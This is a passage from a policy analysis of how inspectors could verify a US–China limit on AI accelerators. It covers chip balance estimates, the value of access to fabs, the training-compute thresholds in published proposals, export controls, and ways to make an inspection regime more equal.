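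EUV is therefore unlikely to help a secret fab in the next few years. If it eventually works, each wafer could carry more computing capacity, so a state could make the same number of hidden H100-equivalents with fewer wafers. There would also be no foreign sales record, except perhaps for some of the parts.

### Counting machines at the toolmaker

As China makes more of its own lithography machines, inspectors will have to count them at the factory, as they would count chips at a fab. Counting machines should be much easier because there are far fewer of them. Aishengna plans to make 20 in 2027, while SMIC can process tens of thousands of wafers a month. Inspectors could record each machine's serial number before it left the factory, follow the machine to a declared fab and check later that it was still there.

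Inspectors could also check sales of imported parts for as long as Aishengna needs them. If a Japanese company had supplied parts for 25 machines and inspectors had counted only 20, they could ask to see the parts for the other five. Once Chinese companies make every important part, this check would no longer work, because a secret toolmaker could supply a secret fab without buying anything significant abroad.

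The machine count would be far more reliable if it began before then. In late 2026, nearly all the immersion machines in China are from ASML or Nikon, and only a handful are domestic. If inspectors start in the mid-2030s instead, they may find many domestic machines with no foreign record, and would have to reconstruct the toolmakers' past production as well as the fabs'.

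## Adding up the balance for China and deciding what can be certified

Nobody seems to have published a full chip balance for China, but public estimates now exist for nearly every entry. The easiest year to work out is 2026. Suppose an agreement had taken effect on 1 January 2026, China had declared its accelerators, and inspectors had visited every declared site and counted the accelerators there by 31 December. The balance would then give the largest stock that China could still be hiding.

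### The 2026 balance from outside estimates

All figures are in H100-equivalents.

| Entry | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock: legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Opening stock: smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
| Opening stock: Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Production | 1,100,000 | 200,000 to 1,500,000 |
| Legal imports | 80,000 | 70,000 to 95,000 |
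| Smuggled imports | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Exports | 0 | 0 |
| Retirements | −40,000 | −90,000 to −8,000 |
| Total before verified holdings | 3,268,000 | |

The opening stock and its 90% intervals come from ChinaTalk and exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Using Epoch AI's smuggling figure instead of ChinaTalk's would add about 200,000 to the total and barely change the error.

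The central estimate for production is Epoch AI's 880,000 for Huawei plus 220,000 for other Chinese designers. The low end comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It estimated, as quoted by the Hudson Institute, that Huawei would make only 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. A B300 is an Nvidia chip worth about 2.5 H100s, so that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's figure for Huawei. The high end is two million Huawei chips, from McGuire's aggressive case for the Council on Foreign Relations, plus the same 220,000 for other designers. This range covers only published estimates, so actual production could fall outside it.

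The table's figure for legal imports is based on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales, at an assumed price of $25,000 to $35,000 per chip. It excludes the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. If inspectors found those chips by serial number, imports and verified holdings would rise by the same amount, so the remainder would not change.

No public estimate of smuggling in 2026 seems to exist, so the table repeats ChinaTalk's figure for 2025. That figure is fragile, since news of the Super Micro case raised the median in ChinaTalk's simulation from 240,000 to 312,000. Retirements are estimated by assuming that between 0.45% and 5% of the opening stock failed during the year.

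Now suppose that China declares 3,268,000 H100-equivalents and inspectors find every one. The central estimate of the remainder is zero, but each entry could be higher than its central estimate. If *d* is the distance from an entry's central estimate to the end of its range that would leave more chips unaccounted for, and the errors are independent, the combined error is roughly

√(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + *d*₃² + …)

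This comes to about 1.04 million H100-equivalents. Adding the errors directly would give 1.9 million, but that assumes every estimate is wrong in the same direction. The errors are probably partly correlated, because whatever made the estimate of past smuggling too low would probably affect the 2026 estimate too. Allowing for this gives about 1.2 million.

Smuggling accounts for 80% of the sum of the squared errors in the formula, and past and present Chinese production accounts for nearly all the rest. ChinaTalk warns that its total is reliable only to within an order of magnitude, so even 1.2 million may be too low.

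### What access to the plants changes

Suppose instead that inspectors had worked in China's declared fabs, memory makers and packaging plants throughout 2026. The calculation needs three more assumptions:

- They count the year's production to within 2%, or 22,000 H100-equivalents.
- They reconstruct the earlier Chinese-made stock from plant records to within 10%, or 90,000.
- They witness the destruction of every retired chip.

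The largest possible remainder falls only to about 940,000. Smuggled chips never passed through a Chinese fab, and they now account for 98% of the error.

To reduce that error, the verifier would have to match the foreign designers' serial numbers against chips found around the world. About 40 million H100-equivalents probably existed by late 2026. If inspectors located 99.5% of the foreign ones, up to 200,000 would be missing, and all of them could be in China.

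| | Without access to Chinese plants | With access |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling estimated from outside | 1,040,000 | 940,000 |
| Foreign chips matched worldwide | 650,000 | 290,000 |

Plant access alone therefore removes about a tenth of the uncertainty, but more than half once the verifier has dealt with smuggling.

Access to the plants also becomes more valuable each year, because production adds a new error annually, while past smuggling adds only one, to the opening stock. If production grew by 50% a year and outside estimates stayed equally uncertain in percentage terms, the errors for 2026 to 2028 would be 400,000, 600,000 and 900,000 H100-equivalents. If all three were undercounts, 1.9 million H100-equivalents could be missing from the total. With inspectors in the plants, the figure would be about 105,000.

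The outside range for production also assumes that memory stays scarce. If China had a large secret source of memory, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would not be a safe upper limit. Patel and colleagues think SMIC's full advanced capacity could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year.

None of these results accounts for undeclared plants. A hidden packaging line could use old dies from TSMC, which might be enough for 450,000 H100-equivalents if SMIC had made half the dies Huawei used by the end of 2025. SMIC's logs would show how many of the dies Huawei used were made by SMIC. If TSMC's records were also available, a 10% error in the logs could hide only about 42,000 H100-equivalents.

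### What an agreement would forbid

Whether 290,000 is a tolerable remainder depends on the limit. Proposals usually limit the total number of operations in a training run. *n* H100-equivalents, running at a share *u* of their rated speed, complete *F* operations in

*t* = *F*/(*n* × 989 × 10¹² × *u*) seconds

The 989 × 10¹² figure is an H100's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues use that speed to define an H100-equivalent, whereas Epoch AI uses the 8-bit speed. The two definitions give a chip different ratings unless it is, like the H100, twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

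Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, puts the limit at 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both put it at 10²⁷ and would regulate runs above 10²⁵. The table assumes 40% utilisation.

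| Operations | Proposed ban | Time with 80,000 H100-equivalents | Time with 290,000 | Stock that would need six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | 9 hours | 2.4 hours | 160 |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 3.7 days | 1 day | 1,600 |
| 10²⁶ | None of the four | 37 days | 10 days | 16,000 |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre | 1 year | 101 days | 160,000 |

The times are for chips that work together efficiently. A hidden stock of mixed models at scattered sites would be slower, perhaps by several times. But even a tenfold slowdown shifts each time by only one row, and 290,000 H100-equivalents would still reach 10²⁴ in about a day.

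Two of the proposals also cap the speed of a computing cluster. *A Narrow Path* would ban clusters above 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and Aguirre would ban them above 10²⁰, or about 100,000. The best remainder in the China example is larger than either cap.

The draft by Scher and colleagues has the strictest limits, and counting chips could not enforce all of them. It exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents from monitoring, because 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. But it limits further training of models that existed before the agreement to 10²³ operations, which an exempt cluster could reach in about ten weeks at the same speed. The draft relies on research bans and other evidence to cover activity on this scale.

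Baker and colleagues aim for the easier task of detecting the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. Five thousand H100s running for six months would complete about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A remainder of 290,000 is 58 times that number of chips, so the balance still could not rule out such use.

A state could also spread a hidden stock of chips across many sites to avoid a search for buildings. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, so 58 sites, each below the 10 MW level, could hold 290,000 H100-equivalents. The state would have to keep all 58 secret.

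### What a verifier could sign

A verifier has to decide in advance what size of hidden stock, *Q*, matters. If the agreement bans runs of 10²⁷ operations and other states need six months' warning, *Q* is 160,000 H100-equivalents.

| What the balance shows | What the verifier could sign |
|---|---|
| The largest plausible remainder is below *Q* | There is no hidden stock above the stated size |
| The remainder could be zero but could also exceed *Q* | Inspectors found no evidence of a hidden stock |
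| Even the smallest plausible remainder is above zero | Some chips are unaccounted for |
| The state refused access, or key records are missing | No finding |

If a verifier had only outside estimates, the most it could certify for China is that it found no evidence of a hidden stock of chips. That conclusion would resemble the IAEA's finding on South Africa but have much weaker support, because the IAEA had the enrichment plant's own records.

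With plant access and worldwide matching, it could sign a finding such as "China has no hidden stock above 290,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly 95% confidence, provided that it has no undeclared fab or packaging plant." The condition belongs in the finding because the count can't test it. If China had declared everything except its smuggled chips, the finding would be different, since the central estimate of the remainder would be about 760,000.

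A remainder of 290,000 is still too large for any limit in the table. To get below 160,000, inspectors would have to locate 99.8% of foreign chips and know the earlier Chinese-made stock to within 8%. That would be very hard but seems possible with good records. For a limit of 10²⁶, *Q* is 16,000, or about half a percent of China's stock. Only a chip-by-chip count could detect a quantity that small.

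A finding that falls short of the limit can still deter cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows a rule from cryptography: a party that wants to stay hidden won't cheat if the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. With a 30% chance of detection, the loss would have to be at least 3.3 times the gain. Three independent checks, each with a 30% chance, would together have a 66% chance of detecting the cheating, so a loss of about 1.5 times the gain would be enough.

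This reasoning is useful, but it depends on numbers that nobody has. A government that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive military advantage might value the gain so highly that no realistic penalty would outweigh it.

Stating the remainder may also be politically awkward. War on the Rocks argues that limits on what inspectors may see leave some uncertainty, which domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand more assurance. "Up to 290,000" would give them a number to quote. A vaguer finding would be easier to defend in public, but the other party would learn less from it about its actual risk.

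### Why the same remainder becomes more serious

The number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year, according to research cited by Scher and colleagues. Chips are also improving. Scher and Thiergart give a rate of about 1.6-fold a year for performance per watt. If both trends continued, a task that takes 10²⁶ operations now would become much easier to hide:

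| Years from now | Operations needed | H100-equivalents needed to finish in six months | Power, using that year's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 16,000 | 16 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 5,300 | 3.3 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,800 | 0.7 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 590 | 0.14 MW |

The site would drop below the 10 MW level within a year. A hidden stock of 290,000 H100-equivalents could do the same task in ten days now and in nine hours after three years, with no added chips. *Q* would have to fall by a factor of three each year to give the same protection, while the verifier's error in the opening stock would stay the same.

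A single discovery can have a larger effect than the trend. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A verifier might have no warning of the next one.

The draft agreement would ban much of the research behind these improvements. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* estimates that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold reduction would take at least ten years instead of one, and a fixed remainder would be much less of a problem.

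However, the research ban would be hard to enforce by counting chips. The same paper cites a 2025 study which found that researchers had used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft would let anyone keep 16 unmonitored. Other research from 2025 is more reassuring, because it found that several of the most important innovations give different benefits at large and small scales. A secret team would therefore need a bigger cluster to find out which ideas work, and a hidden stock of 290,000 would be big enough.

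AI systems may also take over much of the research, in which case a hidden stock of chips could run many AI researchers as well as train models. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026) says that the price of a given amount of AI output falls by 98% a year, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30%. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so the compute needed for that output probably falls more slowly than 98% a year.

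### When the remainder is too large

If the verifier can't bring the remainder below *Q*, the parties can reduce production, restrict what chips can do, or look for evidence that doesn't depend on counting.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a plant that inspectors can't track would have to stop making AI chips until they can. This would prevent new errors from building up, but would do nothing about chips that already exist. The world would lose little compute, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, but the loss to China would be large. Chinese-made chips are about three-quarters of China's new supply in the 2026 balance, and Huawei alone expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips that year.

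Inspectors would also have to verify a halt, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They would not need to know the yield, since a single new AI die would be a violation, but they would need to examine wafers on lines that make phone chips. A state that had refused to let them track production might refuse this too. Closing the whole fab instead would be easier to confirm from outside, but it would also end the fab's production of phone chips.

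**Capping output.** The production cap in the same draft is meant to allow enough chips to replace old ones and grow modestly, but not enough for anyone to break out of the agreement quickly. If 5% of China's 3.27 million H100-equivalents failed each year, replacing them would take about 163,000 a year. With a 2% counting error, only about 3,300 of those could go missing each year, compared with 22,000 at the 2026 level of production. A cap therefore reduces how many chips a good count could miss, but without access to the plants nobody could tell whether China was respecting it.

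Chips could be built to require a fresh digital licence every few weeks and stop working without one. A hidden chip would then soon be useless, so small counting errors would matter much less. According to Astral Codex Ten, chips in the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario would eventually contain cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time, with cruder switches until that software is ready. Astral Codex Ten guesses that Plan A's chip rules as a whole would raise prices by a few percent, and expects the ordinary fall in chip prices to hide the increase.

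The technology isn't ready. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop restrictions that could withstand a state secretly trying to break them. Adding them to existing chips might take another one to two years, and only if inspectors already knew where the chips were, so hidden chips would remain unrestricted.

The United States could not trust a lock on an Ascend chip, because Chinese firms would have designed and made it, and China would have the same reason to distrust a lock on an Nvidia chip. A Chinese fab could also produce some Ascend chips without the lock. Inspectors would have to check the circuits of a sample of chips, which is more intrusive than counting them. Built-in restrictions are therefore most useful for chips that China imports, and inspectors would still have to monitor the fab for chips that China makes itself.

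Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, any of which might reveal a hidden cluster. These methods need little new technology and could start quickly. They can find chips of any origin, so they are especially valuable against smuggled chips, the largest source of error in the China balance. Their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

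In a simple model where each person has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting the secret in a given year, a project with 500 people has a 92% chance of exposure within the year, while one with 50 people has a 22% chance. Running 58 secret data centres would probably take hundreds of people, but storing switched-off chips in a few warehouses might take only dozens. According to *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from MIRI, the research institute where Scher and colleagues work, it is highly unlikely that anyone could keep a large distributed training operation secret. This is a stronger argument against a hidden stock in use than against one in storage.

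Rewards could make people more willing to report. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A government caught hiding chips might never pay a penalty, so the agreement would need its own fund for rewards. The paper also proposes asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which would probably matter more than money to an engineer in a secret state programme.

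Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. The paper suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from the inspectors, but a researcher is unlikely to reveal a state secret with a government official in the room. Polygraphs would not solve this. The CIA and the National Security Agency require them for all staff, but scientists have not established that polygraphs work for screening.

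Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the state's permission, but they often can't show it without exposing its source. A government may therefore believe its own agencies but be unable to persuade the other parties or the verifier. Intelligence is more useful for choosing where to inspect than as part of a finding that both sides sign.

The reassurance a government can take from a search that finds nothing depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a hidden stock, and its search had a 70% chance of finding one if it existed. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a hidden stock falls to about 7%. That gives the government about 93% confidence in compliance, above the 90% that Baker and colleagues mention as a level a verifier might accept. A government that started at 50% would still see a 23% chance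 of a hidden stock after the same search, too high to meet that level.

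## Whether a United States–China regime would be unequal

In the 2026 example, China could have hidden up to 290,000 H100-equivalents even with inspectors in every declared Chinese plant. An American negotiator could object that China would get better assurance about the United States with far less effort.

An American accelerator leaves records at several companies. Nvidia designs it, TSMC makes the dies in Taiwan, a South Korean firm usually supplies the memory, and a server builder sells the finished machine. Most of these companies publish audited accounts, and they operate under at least three governments. To hide 100,000 accelerators, the United States would need all of them to falsify their books to match. An Ascend 950 has a Chinese designer, a Chinese foundry and a memory maker that Huawei has not named, so one government could probably get every record changed. Identical rules requiring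 both countries to declare their chips and open their sales records would therefore probably expose a false American declaration but could easily miss a Chinese one. This difference would grow as China made more of its own chips.

No published proposal seems to make this argument in full, though Ansari's warning that hardware controls depend on concentrated manufacturing comes close.

### What China could check about the United States

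The United States is also a producing state. Intel has advanced fabs in Oregon and Arizona, and the US government took a stake of about 10% in the company in August 2025. TSMC also makes dies for Nvidia in Arizona. If Intel designed, printed and packaged an accelerator in the United States, the memory might be the only part with a record abroad. Washington subsidises domestic fabs to depend less on Taiwan. If the policy succeeds, American chips will leave fewer foreign records, and the two countries' positions will become more alike.

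The American stock of AI chips is also much larger than China's, which makes a given number of chips easier to hide. If Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle still owned over 70% of the world's AI compute in late 2026, they had about 28 million H100-equivalents.

| | China | Five American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Stock (H100-equivalents) | 3.3 million | 28 million |
| 290,000 hidden chips, as a share of the stock | 9% | 1% |
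| Chips still missing if inspectors find 99.5% | 16,000 | 140,000 |

A hidden cluster of 290,000 chips could train the same forbidden model in either country. Because the United States has far more chips, China would need a far more accurate count of them to get the same protection. Outside estimates are not nearly accurate enough. Epoch AI's estimate of Oracle's chips was off by around 1 million H100-equivalents, which is more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate for all the chips in China at the end of 2025. The verification proposals do not seem to consider this difference between the two countries' stocks.

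American chips are easy to audit mainly for Americans, because China would have to trust BIS's licence files and companies that obey the laws of the United States or its partners. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressured staff to approve H200 sales faster. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the Commerce Department cleared a Beijing firm with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company to assemble H200 servers. These reports suggest careless checking rather than forgery, but if they are right, a licence is weak evidence of who ends up with the chips, and senior officials can affect how carefully staff check.

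TSMC's records would be better evidence, but they are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as part of China. Taiwan would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors at its most valuable company, and Beijing would not sign an agreement that treated Taiwan as a state. The IAEA has worked around a similar problem, inspecting nuclear plants in Taiwan for decades even though Taiwan is not a member.

One advantage for China is that its analysts can learn a lot without a treaty, because American companies publish building permits, power contracts and accounts, and journalists can investigate them freely. Identical inspections would therefore probably teach the United States more than they would teach China. In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's proposal that the two countries photograph each other from the air, and Khrushchev called it an espionage plot. China might likewise consider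 equal inspections unfair, even if the United States thought they favored China.

Access to China's fabs and packaging plants would help Americans count Ascend chips. In the China balance, once inspectors had counted production and reconstructed the older Chinese-made stock, smuggled foreign chips accounted for 98% of the remaining error, so the biggest uncertainty about declared Chinese industry would concern Nvidia's chips rather than Huawei's. **The claim that the regime would be unequal is therefore strong for an agreement that relies on sales records, but much weaker for one that gives both sides access to fabs and packaging plants.** China could still have an undeclared plant, and its secrecy would make such a plant harder to discover than an American one.

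Baker takes reciprocal access seriously in the plan for fabs, but if Harack and colleagues are right to doubt that governments would accept it, the inequality would remain.

### Chip sales to China in 2026

A verifier could learn more about China's stock if more of it came from foreign sellers. The United States moved in that direction in January 2026, when BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and began to judge applications case by case. According to Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, total shipments to China cannot exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, and exporters must show that the sales will not delay American orders. The chips also pass through the United States for testing, which lets the government collect a 25% tariff.

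Tang and Tran cite an estimate that these terms would allow China just under a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable accelerators Chinese fabs were expected to make in 2026. The US government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne.

Few chips arrived at first. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far. Beijing also controlled imports. It approved some only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, according to reports that Tang and Tran cite, and James reports that by August it was issuing import licences case by case. Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) quotes analysts who thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips without giving up on self-sufficiency.

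By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, and Nvidia had stopped shipping. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company's sales forecast included no more licensed chips of that generation for China. She did not say whether the halt was permanent.

On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule restricting another route, Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in other countries. The rule requires a licence for AI chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, among other places. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or only about 760 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have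 90 days to get a licence.

The rule requires a licence for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Sales to American-owned buyers in these countries are exempt, but the exporter has to report them, which would help a verifier.

### How export controls affect what a verifier can see

If export controls lead a Chinese company to buy an Ascend instead of a licensed H200, a future verifier loses an outside record of the sale.

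Tang and Tran make the related argument that strict conditions give China more reason to rely on its own chips, and may shorten the period in which its dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage. They don't apply this argument to treaty verification, and nobody else seems to have done so in detail, but the China balance gives an idea of the downside.

Outside estimates of China's 2026 production could be too low by about 400,000 H100-equivalents out of 1.1 million, or 36%. Suppose China had bought a million H200s and inspectors could find 99.5% of them by serial number, leaving 5,000 missing. With a 36% error, Chinese fabs would add the same uncertainty by making 14,000 H100-equivalents that inspectors couldn't count. Considering only verification, blocking the sale of a million H200s would do more harm than good if it caused even that small an increase in Chinese production.

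Controls also encourage smuggling, the largest source of error in the China balance. The new rule on remote access could make this worse. The million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad are relatively easy to check, because they are in commercial data centres outside China and cloud companies meter their use for billing. Tang and Tran expect that tighter rules on renting could push these companies to buy chips instead, including smuggled ones.

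The main reply is that export controls keep the unverified stock small. McGuire supports the controls because they limit China's computing capacity, as do Patel and colleagues, though neither discusses a later inspection regime. The reply is strongest for controls on chipmaking machines and memory. If those controls halved China's production in 2026, a 36% error would amount to 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 400,000. Controls on finished chips don't limit Chinese production directly, and they lead customers who might have preferred Nvidia to buy from Huawei.

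It is also unclear how much American policy still affects Chinese production. In 2026 Washington allowed H200 sales to China, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. Tang and Tran judge that the sales were not changing China's plans to replace foreign technology. This weakens the case for selling chips to preserve visibility, since China may build up its own production either way. The controls may still have had an effect earlier, because Beijing adopted its current policy after years of American restrictions.

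A million more H200s would also give China more computing power if it never signed an agreement, or signed one and later left. Better visibility is useful only if an agreement is fairly likely, and it seems a poor reason to sell chips that Washington would otherwise withhold. But it is a good reason for Washington to keep proper records of the chips it does sell. Since licensed H200s already pass through the United States, BIS could require a list of every serial number at little extra cost.

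### What the two governments have said about checking AI

In 2025, neither government seems to have proposed that the two countries inspect each other's chips. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended using location verification to keep American chips out of hostile countries. Later that month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip and mentioned American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. When President Trump told the United Nations in September that his administration would develop an "AI verification system" that everyone could trust, he meant using AI to enforce the ban on biological weapons.

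The two governments talked about AI much more in 2026. Before President Xi's visit to Washington that September, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) described each country as seeing the other as the problem, and Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the discussion did not include chip export controls.

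Less than a week later, the two sides agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports both agreements. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and the quoted wording does not mention inspections, declarations of chips or any other way of checking what the other side is doing.

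Cooperation seemed less certain within days. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that Trump had instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote access rule took effect. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they discussed superintelligence without defining it. The article does not make clear what the guardrails would be. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes.

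Bessent reported the most specific result the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. Counting chips would not help verify the agreement, since a weapon can run a small model on very little hardware.

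By early December 2026, neither government seems to have publicly offered to let the other inspect its data centres or fabs, or asked to inspect the other's. The AI incident channel could still be used later to exchange chip declarations. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, essentially secure message links, and soon used them to exchange the notifications that the INF Treaty required. But talks on verification would have to cover export controls, because inspectors in a Chinese fab would see which foreign machines it had.

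### Ways to make an agreement more equal

Negotiators could try to make the rules, the inspectors or the resulting risks equal, but no single design achieves all three.

| Design | What would be equal | What would remain unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror-image inspections | The rules for plants in each country | How much of each side's supply the inspectors see |
| A neutral inspectorate | Who inspects and who holds the records | How easily each state could falsify its records |
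| Different limits | The risk from hidden chips, in theory | The number of chips each side may own |
| Importing states first | The rules for importers | China and the United States would stay outside |

If the United States and China each opened only the plants on their own territory, reciprocal inspections like those at Votkinsk and Magna would look equal but reveal less about the American chip supply. China would open SMIC, CXMT and Huawei's fabs, where most of its new chips begin. The United States would open Intel's fabs and TSMC's in Arizona, but Taiwan would still make most dies for American accelerators. Equal access would therefore have to include TSMC's fabs in Taiwan and the memory plants in South Korea. Taiwan and South Korea would bear the burden of inspections under an agreement between two other governments, and would probably want something in return.

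A neutral inspectorate would make access to TSMC easier, because Taiwan could admit an international body's staff without admitting China's. It could also collect records directly from both sides, so China would not have to trust BIS. But forged records could fool a neutral inspectorate too, so it would have to count chips, scrap and machines itself, with engineers who understand advanced fabs. Most such engineers work for the companies it would inspect or for their competitors.

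Argentina and Brazil have used both a joint inspectorate, ABACC, and a neutral one, the IAEA, since the early 1990s. Both were producing states, with their own uranium enrichment plants. ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. In 2004, Brazil put panels in front of its centrifuges at Resende to protect trade secrets, and the IAEA eventually accepted an arrangement that let it account for the uranium without a full view of the machines. Argentina and Brazil were far less hostile to each other than the United States and China are, and had already begun to cooperate on nuclear energy. Still, their system seems a better model for chips than the INF Treaty, because it covers production of something that both sides may keep making.

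The limits could also differ according to how many hidden chips inspectors can't rule out. Suppose China could own 3 million H100-equivalents, but inspectors couldn't exclude a hidden stock of 290,000. The agreement could cut its declared allowance to 2.71 million until inspectors could lower that estimate, which would reward China for opening its plants to them. The same rule would have to apply to the United States. It would keep each side's total within the cap, but it would not prevent a forbidden training run, because any hidden chips could still be used for one.

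Permanently different limits would also be hard to sustain politically. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. It would be better to set the same maximum hidden stock for both sides and let the inspections differ. Inspectors would spend more time at fabs in China and more time at data centres in the United States, where the count would have to be over eight times as accurate in percentage terms.

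States that import all their chips could let inspectors count them before China and the United States agree to anything. Inspectors could practise there on real data centres. Their counts would also improve the later count for China, because a foreign chip they find in Abu Dhabi or Kuala Lumpur can't be in Shenzhen.

Importers would have good reason to fear remaining the only states under inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections of states without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers it recognises open only the facilities they choose. To avoid the same division, importers could make their commitments expire on a fixed date unless both China and the United States had admitted inspectors by then.
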